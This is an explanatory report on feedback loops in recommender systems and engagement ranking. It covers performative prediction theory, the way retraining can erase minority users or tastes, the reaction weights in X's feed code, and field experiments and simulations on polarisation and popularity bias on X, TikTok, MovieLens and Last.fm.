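A model with θ = 1/6 has a slightly lower average squared error than the stable model (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), even though it predicts that 66.7% of fans will click when only 63.3% do. Its exaggerated predictions push clicks further from 50:50, which makes them easier to predict. A company that chose models by their long-run accuracy could therefore end up making its users more predictable.

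For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss function measures how bad the predictions are. γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how fast its slope can change. The multiplier is at most εβ/γ. For example, if ε = 0.2 and β is twice γ, each retraining removes at least 60% of the remaining distance.

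If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. But a loop that breaks the condition may still settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, with suitable normalisation or regularisation, even a small signal that the model cannot influence can make retraining converge despite strong feedback.

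At least two of the original assumptions fail on large platforms. One is that the loss has a minimum curvature γ with respect to the model's parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

The original theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company uses it, but a music listener's tastes may reflect years of earlier recommendations. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to data that depend on the whole history of models. If the new data depend on the previous data as well as the current model, one sufficient condition for the loop to settle is the stricter ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. To meet it when β is twice γ, ε must be below a third instead of a half.

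Measuring ε on a live platform would be hard. A company can instead score a fixed set of users and items with each successive model and check whether the changes in the scores are getting smaller.

### Why a stable point can be unfair

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example that starts with a majority of 70% and a minority of 30%. The model has to predict one number for everybody, but the right answer is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which gives the majority an error of 0.09 and the minority an error of 0.49. People leave when the service suits them badly, so the majority's share p grows by a tenth of the difference in errors:

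next p = p + 0.1(2p − 1)

The majority's share rises from 70% to 74%, 78.8%, 84.6%, 91.5% and 99.8%, and in the sixth round the minority is gone. Each round multiplies the majority's distance from an even split by 1.2. The final model makes no errors on the remaining users, and retraining would never change it. An even split is also a fixed point in this example, with equal errors for both groups, but the slightest imbalance grows. "Performatively stable" means only that retraining leaves the model unchanged, so the system may not return to that point after a disturbance.

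A stable point can be unfair even if nobody leaves. In Jin and colleagues' second example, members of both groups try to improve their scores, but one group can put in 20 times as much effort. Retraining raises the model's threshold in response. At the stable point, the model judges everyone in that group correctly but only 88% of the other group, because it rejects qualified people who couldn't inflate their scores enough. On a media platform, the two groups might be creators with and without a marketing budget. Standard fairness measures don't always solve this, because adding a penalty for unequal errors can stop retraining from converging.

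### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study the departure of users in more detail. For each group, they assume:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of users who stay falls as their group's error rises. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and that the share who leave equals the error rate, which is 10% for one group and 40% for the other. Each group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, so the first levels off at 10,000 users and the second at 2,500. The average error is then 16%, down from 25% when the groups were the same size, although the service has not improved for anyone. The next retraining gives the larger group more weight, which may widen the gap between the two error rates.

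Whether a fair starting point lasts depends on how people respond to errors. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the model predicts one number for everyone. When the groups are the same size, it predicts 0, and each group has a squared error of 1. If the share who stay is e^(−error), 37% of each group stays each round, and a small difference in size between the groups grows by about 10% a round.

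If people are less patient and the share who stay is e^(−2 × error), only 14% stay, but the imbalance shrinks by about a third each round. This happens because most users are then newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from both groups. High turnover alone is therefore weak evidence of a runaway loop, and an assessor also needs to know who is joining.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that was similarly accurate at first for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations gave it slightly fewer examples from one group, and the next models fitted the other group better. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Chance determined which group became the minority.

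To get evidence from people, the researchers built ten autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 paid participants to retype tweets using these systems and say whether they would keep using them. A training method that gives extra weight to the worst predictions, without needing to know anyone's group, raised the share of the African-American English group willing to continue from 70% to 85%. However, the researchers assigned dialects to participants at random and simulated the long-run effects from their answers, so the study did not observe real users leaving.

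The model assumes that people decide independently, that more of them always stay when error is lower, and that the number of newcomers never changes. Real users may stay on a service that suits them badly if their friends are there. Newcomers may also resemble existing users, as they do in the sampling simulation by Pagan and colleagues, and this resemblance makes a shrinking group shrink faster.

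Creators can leave too. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with two groups of 100 users and one of 10, where creators tend to quit if they receive less than 10% of exposure. The small group's favourite creator scores 0.9 with them on a relevance scale from 0 to 1. If the platform recommends each group its favourite, this creator gets 10 of 210 recommendations, or 4.8%, and will almost certainly quit. The best creator left for the small group scores 0.2. Each recommendation is the best available at the time, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem.

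### Tastes that feed on themselves

A loop can also run away within a single user. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, write μ for a user's interest in an item, with negative values for dislike. In their simplest model, each time the service shows the item the user's interest changes by a fixed rule:

next μ = (1 + k)μ + b

The constant b is added to the user's interest at each showing, and k determines whether strong interest reinforces itself. If k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and reaches 2.6 after ten showings. If k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, the user gradually tires of the item, and her interest settles at 2 wherever it started. Interest settles for any k between −2 and 0 and runs away if k is positive. If k is below −2, interest swings up and down by growing amounts.

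Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests weakly degenerate if they eventually drift beyond any limit, even if they sometimes return, and strongly degenerate if they eventually stay beyond any limit. Interests become strongly degenerate when each change is limited in size and, beyond some level, interest tends to keep moving in the same direction.

They then simulated a user whose interest in an item rises when she clicks on it and falls when she ignores it. The service showed her five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five algorithms they compared soon narrowed her recommendations and strongest interests to about five items. An algorithm that knew her interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two that had to learn from clicks. Even random recommendations drove her interests to extremes, though much more slowly, because under the assumed psychology this happens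 with any item the service keeps showing. The remedies they studied included exploration and a steadily growing catalogue, so that no item has to appear indefinitely.

The crucial assumption is therefore about how users respond. If they get bored, k is negative and the problem disappears. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that users' interests are hidden and need a good proxy. They also treat items as independent and study one user at a time, but on a real service, enjoying one crime drama may raise interest in others, and friends influence each other.

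In the simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), consumption became more concentrated over time, but the increases slowed as if approaching a ceiling, while the diversity of each individual's consumption kept falling. Whether a loop seems to be settling can therefore depend on which of the two an assessor measures.

### Platforms that plan ahead

In most of these models, the recommender looks only one round ahead. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) uses control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to model one that plans for the effects of its recommendations. The users in the model influence each other's opinions on several topics. The platform chooses recommendations to maximise a long-run score that rewards engagement and penalises polarisation and large departures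 from the opinions people would have held anyway. If the weights on these aims meet simple conditions, the best strategy leads to stable opinions. If engagement has too much weight, the system can become unstable.

A simplified version with one user shows why. Let x be how far her opinion has moved from where it would otherwise be, and suppose the platform tries to minimise (c − e)x², where c is the penalty for moving her and e is the reward for the extra engagement. If c is larger than e, moving her further always increases this quantity, so the platform has a reason to stop. If e is larger, moving her further always decreases it. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) analyses the second case and finds that an optimal strategy may then fail to stabilise opinions, or may not exist. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of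 Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) restricts the design to the first case.

*Stay or Stray* (2026) applies similar mathematics to two classes of users and derives a critical threshold. Once one class's representation exceeds the threshold, the system moves towards serving that class alone. Under a further condition on how much the two classes vary, the threshold does not rise during this shift, so the system cannot escape that outcome. The result makes the worry about majorities more precise, because a larger group does not automatically take over if it is below the threshold.

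These are theoretical results about simplified users, and they require a known rule for how opinions change, which no platform has. They also depend on what makes people engage. Many such models assume that people engage most with what they already agree with, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that people also engage with posts that offend or enrage them. A ranking that rewards those reactions could push opinions in a different direction than the equations predict.

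## Checking what an engagement-based ranking promotes

Whether a feed promotes agreement or outrage depends partly on the weight the company gives each reaction. Bekavac and Mayer read a version of X's code in which every weight defaulted to zero. X has since added its working weights. Antipov (2026) gives the date as 13 August 2026 in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Anyone can now calculate which posts the formula favours and compare the result with studies of what people see.

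### The weights behind X's feed

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes a model that predicts about sixty actions for each post and viewer. The score is still a weighted sum of these predictions. The table gives some of the weights. The weight for "not interested" comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log of changes to the code.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
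|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Clicking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights in the code multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of past reactions. Some readers of the code therefore erred in concluding that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023, so the score stays positive. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score noticeably. To find out what a ranking rewards, an assessor therefore needs to know how likely each action is as well as its weight.

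X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps 43.75%. The system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place, which is a form of exploration.

The weights change often. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that in documentation Twitter released in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. A reply had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in August 2026. Mick found that by early December the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had changed to −55.72.

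### Seventy supporters and thirty opponents

In this invented example, 70 of a service's 100 users support a new cycle lane and 30 oppose it. Post A praises the lane and post B attacks it. The table shows the scores that X's August weights produce from four sets of predictions. A single list for everyone, such as a page of trending posts, ranks the posts by average score. A personal feed first shows each user the post that scores higher for them.

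| Predicted reactions | Average score of A | Average score of B | First in the shared list | First in personal feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side has a 10% chance of liking its own post | 0.035 | 0.015 | A | A for 70 users, B for 30 |
| Same likes, and opponents have a 4% chance of replying to B | 0.035 | 0.075 | B | A for 70 users, B for 30 |
| Same likes, but supporters have the 4% chance of replying to B | 0.035 | 0.155 | B | B for all 100 |
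| As in the row above, and supporters have a 1% chance of clicking "not interested" in B | 0.035 | −0.147 | A | A for 70 users, B for 30 |

If the ranking counts only likes, A scores 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.035 and B scores 0.3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.015. The majority's post ranks first in the shared list only because more people agree with it. Personal feeds remove this advantage, as long as the model predicts both groups' reactions equally well.

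If opponents also reply to B, their replies add 0.3 × 0.04 × 5 = 0.06 to its average, and the smaller group's post ranks first. Any reply rate above 1.3% would be enough to put it there.

When supporters reply angrily to B, it now scores 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 for each of them, while A scores 0.05. B therefore comes first even in the feeds of people who disagree with it. The opponents' view gets more exposure than it would from opponents' likes alone, but most of the people who see it dislike it.

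A 1% chance that a supporter will click "not interested" subtracts 0.43 from B's score for that supporter and puts A back at the top of their feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula as a good feature, because it lets users teach the system what they don't want. The weight only has this effect if annoyed users click "not interested" often enough to outweigh their replies.

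Engagement can thus favour a majority or a divisive minority, and perhaps both at different stages. X finds some candidate posts by searching for ones its model predicts will suit the user. A larger group supplies more of the data for that search, so its posts may be easier to find. Post B can provoke users only if the system retrieves it first. Outside researchers usually see only the finished feed, so they can't tell which stage produced a skew.

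### What the ranking added on Twitter

In an audit published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated both sets in random order in February 2023. Political tweets in the ranked feed scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed on both partisanship and hostility towards the other political side.

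Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. After reading the ranked feed's political tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They felt slightly happier after reading the ranked feed as a whole, so the algorithm amplified emotion in general as well as anger.

Participants' own politics could have affected their ratings, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. The audit is good evidence that this ranking amplified divisive political content more than people's choice of accounts to follow would explain. It did not test whether the ranking promoted views that most users held.

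As described earlier, participants liked the ranked feed slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less. Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one.

Almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. In the cycle lane example, a feed based on stated preferences would similarly show supporters post A but not post B. However, Milli and colleagues could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, and this pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile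 tweets, hostility fell sharply, and people did not see more content from their own side.

The effect may also depend on how people define their own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased exposure to people's own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. A finding about political sides therefore can't be assumed to apply to ethnic or religious minorities.

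### Replies and stated values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gap between behaviour and preferences. They surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and tradition, and collected their feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to reflect their values, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

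The study's result seems narrower than the summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which says people engage more with content they disagree with. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said the mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions.

A rare reaction can still matter if it has a large weight. If the 93.2% of interactions that weren't replies were all likes, X's August 2026 weights would give replies about 42% of the total points. This is a rough illustration, because the interactions are two years older than the weights and included reposts.

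The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein said this might be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats reply more often to posts they oppose. The study was observational, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch, though X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted that explanation. Bier said the model's reply predictions had contributed most to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that a "15x boost" for replies to friends had cut it by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which multiplies the weight by four rather than 15.

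Epstein and colleagues measured values, which are broader than political opinions. In their article for Stuff, they report that X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people in one experiment and 250 in another could set the importance of different values in their feeds. The resulting feeds differed substantially from those that engagement ranking had given them.

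### Whether ranked feeds change political views

Amplifying a viewpoint doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, Nature) reports a field experiment that tested persuasion in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Because 76% of participants had used the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

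| Outcome | Effect of switching on, in percentage points | Effect of switching off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
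| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

The comparison for switching off included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the one for switching on, so a small sample does not explain its lack of effects. Neither switch changed party allegiance or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

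In participants' chronological feeds, 32.0% of posts were liberal and 14.6% were conservative, so political posts split about 69 to 31, close to the 70/30 example. Ranking raised the liberal share of all posts by 1.0 percentage point and the conservative share by 2.9 points. On this measure, X's algorithm favoured the less common viewpoint, although liberal posts remained almost twice as common. The 69% describes posts, and the share of users who were liberal may differ.

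Some of the biggest changes were in account type and popularity rather than viewpoint. The share of posts from news organisations fell by 15.5 percentage points, and the share from entertainment accounts rose by 9.1. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the comparison feed. This is consistent with popularity bias, but earlier promotion by the algorithm may have produced many of those likes.

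The experiment also doesn't show that engagement caused the conservative shift. In Leibniz HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), an expert argues that populist and right-wing accounts provoke more reactions, so a model trained on reactions would favour them without any instruction from X's owner, Elon Musk. Consistent with this, Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. But they also say their results may depend on the owner's preferences, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

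In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They targeted one kind of content and left the rest of the feed largely alone. A language model flagged posts with at least four of eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. After three days without changes, some participants saw fewer flagged posts for a week, others saw more, and control groups saw their normal feeds.

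In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, exposure to them was 91% lower than in the control group, and participants' feelings towards the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other experiment, exposure rose by 23% and feelings became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. In surveys within the feed, anger fell by about five points on a 100-point scale when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about five when they saw more. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

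Removing hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on the site or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This complicates the claim that engagement ranking specifically rewards hostility. The ranking may promote political posts in general, including hostile ones, or it may promote hostile posts because they draw more of a rare reaction that it weights heavily, as the work on replies suggests.

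The results of these studies conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the content they expected to polarise people and found an effect on hostility towards the other party. Gauthier and colleagues swapped whole feeds, which changed entertainment and news as well as politics, and found no such effect. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election only tested switching from ranked feeds to chronological ones, and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Switching the ranking off had no effect on attitudes on X either.

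### TikTok's feed and comments

The evidence from TikTok is more mixed. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Most were set up to favour one side of a dispute about vaccination, climate change, American politics or whether the earth is flat. Each account searched for matching videos for a day, then used the main feed for 9 or 15 days. It watched, liked and bookmarked the recommended videos that a language model judged to suit it, and skipped the rest. Cooking, which has no opposing sides, was the comparison topic.

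The feed adapted more strongly to an interest in cooking than to an interest in the disputed topics, except American politics. On some disputed topics, such as vaccination and climate change, it tended to steer accounts towards neutral videos. Accounts interested in American politics gradually received more videos opposing the right. Across topics, accounts also tended to receive videos that matched their stance.

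The result for American politics contradicts earlier audits that found a push towards right-leaning videos, and Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain the difference. One period is weak evidence of a permanent political direction. The audit also had only four accounts for each combination of topic and side in each of its two main groups. The accounts never replied angrily to videos they opposed, so the audit couldn't test the route by which post B reached its critics.

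A feed can also show users the same discussion in different orders. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) trained nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts by searching for partisan channels and watching their videos. They then used these accounts and five untrained ones to open the comments on 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 American election.

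Accounts on both sides saw almost the same comments. Of all the comments that two accounts saw between them, the share that only one account saw, called the Jaccard distance, averaged below 0.08. If two accounts each see 50 comments and have 48 in common, the distance is 4/52, or about 0.077. But the order of the comments differed strongly on a quarter of the videos. This could matter because TikTok's website fits only five or six comments on a screen and offers no other way to sort them. A closer look at five videos suggested that some accounts saw comments from their own side higher up, but not consistently.

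*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error which actions steer TikTok's feed. The program made TikTok show twice as much negative mental-health content as in a comparison run. That result concerns topic and mood, and the results for cooking concern taste, so these responses to behaviour don't establish whether TikTok amplifies majority political views.

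### What a short experiment can miss

Switching X's ranking on and switching it off had different effects, possibly because ranking changes which accounts people follow. People in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative accounts. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 9.0 percentage points more posts from such accounts than those of people who never switched, an increase of 60%. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo these choices, so an experiment that only turns it off for existing users can find no effect even though years of ranking have already changed what they see. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

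Short experiments also give little evidence about whether an effect builds up. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a week of altered feeds. If each further week added another 2.1 degrees of warmth and half the existing effect faded every week, the total would settle at 2.1/(1 − 0.5), or 4.2 degrees. If only a tenth faded each week, it would settle at 21 degrees. Both assumptions fit the one-week result. People may also get used to the change, so that later weeks add less.

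An experiment on a few thousand people leaves most of the platform unchanged. Creators still write for the ranking that everyone else uses, and the company still trains its model mostly on the reactions of people outside the experiment. If hostile posts lost exposure for all users, creators might write fewer of them, and the total effect could be larger than the experiment showed. Moderate creators might also gain an audience that the experiment could not give them. A company could measure more of these effects by changing the ranking for entire communities, including their new members, and following them for a year or more.

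## Measuring whether minority users' tastes are lost over repeated retraining

Few researchers can follow a platform's users through a year of retraining, so most evidence about long-run effects on minority tastes comes from simulations. A researcher trains a recommender on real data, such as film ratings, and lets simulated users accept some of its recommendations. The researcher then adds those choices to the data, retrains the model and repeats the process to see whether the minority's recorded tastes change more than the majority's.

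### A simulation with 6,040 film fans

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feedback loop on MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million ratings from a film website. The dataset covers 3,706 films and 6,040 users (4,331 men and 1,709 women). Men supplied 753,769 ratings, or 75%, so women are a minority of both users and ratings.

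Mansoury and colleagues compared three algorithms. UserKNN predicts a user's ratings from those of the 50 most similar users. BPR is a kind of matrix factorisation that learns to rank the films a user has rated above the ones she hasn't. MostPopular recommends the most popular films that each user has not yet rated. For each algorithm, they ran 20 rounds of these steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the ratings for testing and train the algorithm on the rest.
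2. Produce a list of recommendations for every user.
3. Decide at random which films each user accepts, favouring those near the top of the list.
4. Add each accepted film to the user's ratings, unless she has already rated it.

A user accepts the film in position r with probability e^(αr), where α is negative. The paper doesn't give α or the length of the lists. If α were −0.1, a user would have a 90% chance of accepting the first film and a 37% chance of accepting the tenth, and would accept about six of the first ten.

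The simulation also generates a rating for each accepted film. The formula multiplies the film's average rating by the standard deviation of the user's ratings, then adds the user's average rating and some random noise. For a user with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a film that averages 3.5 would get about 7, which the simulation cuts to the maximum of 5. As published, the formula would turn most simulated ratings into fives, which may be a misprint. This matters little for the results on taste, which depend on which films people rated rather than on the scores, although UserKNN does learn from the scores.

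### When average popularity rises

Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for how the loop changes the average popularity of the films in the log. Let P be that average in round t, N the number of ratings, K the number of accepted recommendations and θ the gap in average popularity between the recommended films and the log. Then

Pₜ₊₁ ≈ Pₜ + Kθ/(N + K)

Suppose the log contains 1,000,000 ratings and users accept 60,000 recommendations, about ten per user. If the recommended films have on average 200 more ratings than the films in the log, the log's average film popularity rises by 60,000 × 200 / 1,060,000, or about 11 ratings.

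Popularity keeps growing only if θ stays positive. If the gap halved every round, the next two rises would be about 5 and 3, and the total increase would level off at about 22. If the recommended films were less popular than those in the log, average popularity would fall. Mansoury and colleagues assume that θ is positive in every round, so their formula describes amplification but doesn't prove that it happens.

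In the simulation, the average popularity of recommended items rose under all three algorithms, most steeply under BPR. The share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one user's list fell, again most clearly under BPR.

Anyone repeating the test should measure popularity as a share of all ratings. Twenty rounds of 60,000 acceptances would expand the log from 1 million ratings to 2.2 million. A film that kept the same share would end up with more than twice as many ratings, so it would look more popular if measured by raw count.

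### How far women's recorded tastes moved

To measure taste, Mansoury and colleagues calculated how each user's rated films were divided among 18 genres. They compared these distributions using Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(g) × ln(P(g)/Q(g))

P(g) and Q(g) are the shares of genre g in the two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows as they become more different. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, so a researcher has to keep them in the same order throughout.

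Suppose there are two genres, and men's ratings split 60:40 between action and romance while women's split 40:60. Men supply three quarters of the ratings, so the whole log splits 55:45. The divergence of women's ratings from the whole log is 0.046, compared with 0.005 for men's. If the loop moves women's recorded ratings to 50:50, their divergence from the original log falls to 0.005. Women's ratings now look about as typical as men's, but their divergence from their own starting point has risen from 0 to 0.020.

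The simulation produced a similar pattern. Under all three algorithms, the distance between men's and women's recorded tastes fell sharply. Women's ratings moved towards the original average for all users, which men dominated, while men's moved slightly away from it. Individual women's records also moved further from their starting points than individual men's did.

Only the recorded tastes changed, because the simulation had no real viewers whose preferences could shift. Mansoury and colleagues make this distinction. The result is therefore not evidence that recommendations make women's actual tastes more like men's. The change could still harm women, because a model trained on the altered record might recommend films that suit them less well.

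### Whether being a minority explains the shift

Women in MovieLens 1M rated an average of 144 films each, and men rated 174. If everyone accepted 200 films over the 20 rounds, those films would make up 58% of an average woman's record and 53% of an average man's. Women's records would therefore change somewhat more even if the algorithm served both groups equally well. Mansoury and colleagues suggest grouping users by the size of their record in future work, which would help separate this effect from that of gender.

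Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, tested the effect of group size more directly. They used MovieLens 1M data on 981 men and 278 women who had each rated at least 90 action or romance films. They divided each genre's share of a group's ratings by that genre's share of the films. A score above 1 means the group favours the genre.

Women's preference score for action was 0.97 in their own ratings but 1.14 in their recommendations. When Tsintzou and colleagues repeated the test with 278 men, to match the number of women, women's score in the recommendations was 1.08. They conclude that the imbalance in group size did not cause the shift, although equal numbers reduced it by about a third. The strength of each group's preference also mattered. Men strongly favoured action, with a score of 1.39, while women slightly favoured romance, at 1.03.

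Tests on synthetic data support this explanation. In one, Tsintzou and colleagues combined a group that made 70% of its choices in one category with a group that had no preference. Recommendations for the group with no preference leaned towards that category even when the other group was only 5% of users.

When both groups had equally strong but opposite preferences, group size mattered more. If a group made up 30% or less of users, its recommendations understated its preference. If it made up between 35% and 50%, the recommendations exaggerated the preferences of both groups.

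Tsintzou and colleagues also ran a loop for five rounds with two equal-sized groups that had opposite preferences. The groups became more alike if each initially made less than about 60% of its choices in its favourite category, and moved further apart if their initial preferences were stronger.

### Popularity bias among female listeners

A group can also be served worse if its recommendations are more mainstream than its tastes. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) looked for this among 4,415 women and 15,557 men on the music site Last.fm. The men supplied 83% of the recorded plays.

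For each listener, the researchers compared the average popularity of the recommended songs with that of the songs in her history. They also divided songs into ten popularity bands and used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how closely the mix of bands in her recommendations matched the mix in her history. The table gives figures for the median listener.

| Algorithm | Change in average popularity, women | Change in average popularity, men | Divergence, women | Divergence, men |
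|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | +12% | +9% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| SLIM | +43% | +52% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| BPR | −44% | −50% | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| ALS | +132% | +119% | 4.84 | 4.25 |
| VAE | +314% | +302% | 5.46 | 4.66 |

Lesota and colleagues conclude that four of the five algorithms (all but SLIM) gave women more biased results than men. Measured by average popularity, this is clear only for ItemKNN, ALS and VAE. BPR recommended songs that were less popular on average than the ones people usually played, but the drop was smaller for women, so its recommendations arguably matched women's listening more closely than men's. Measured by divergence, the match was worse for women under all five algorithms, which also predicted women's listening less accurately than men's.

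The choice of algorithm mattered much more than gender. A woman who got her recommendations from ItemKNN had a far closer match than a man who got his from VAE. The study covers one round of recommendation, so it measures bias the model added but not whether bias accumulates.

In *Gender-aware fairness in iterative recommender systems*, Zoralioglu and Yalcin (2025) tested whether effects accumulated over ten rounds on MovieLens 1M, using three other algorithms. Simulated users accepted films from the top of a list of ten, and those with longer records accepted more. According to the abstract, women consistently got less favourable outcomes, but the detailed results are mixed.

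In the first round, all three algorithms recommended items that were more popular than those in users' own histories, but the difference was smaller for women than for men. Under one algorithm, it was 50% for women and 62% for men. That algorithm's popularity bias then grew proportionally more for women, but their lower starting figure affects this comparison, since an increase of ten percentage points would be a 20% rise for women and a 16% rise for men.

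The abstract also says that novelty fell more sharply for women, but the differences in novelty between men and women were not statistically significant. Recommendation accuracy improved more for women than for men under two of the three algorithms. This improvement may be an effect of the loop, because after the first round the films held back for testing could include ones the model had recommended. The paper also misinterprets one of its measures, treating the share of little-known films as the time taken to make a prediction. Overall, it offers only weak evidence that the loop increasingly disadvantages women.

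### Local music over 100 rounds

Nationality provides another test of whether a minority's taste survives. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, simulated 100 rounds with 11,776 Last.fm users and about 100,000 songs. In each round, every user accepted one of ten recommended songs, slightly favoring those near the top. At the start, an average of 18% of the songs in a user's listening history came from their own country. The table shows the change in that share by the end, as a percentage of its starting value.

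| Algorithm | Local share of recommendations | Local share of listening records |
|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | −39.7% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | −10.5% |
| BPR | −6.6% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% (not significant) | +2.1% (not significant) |

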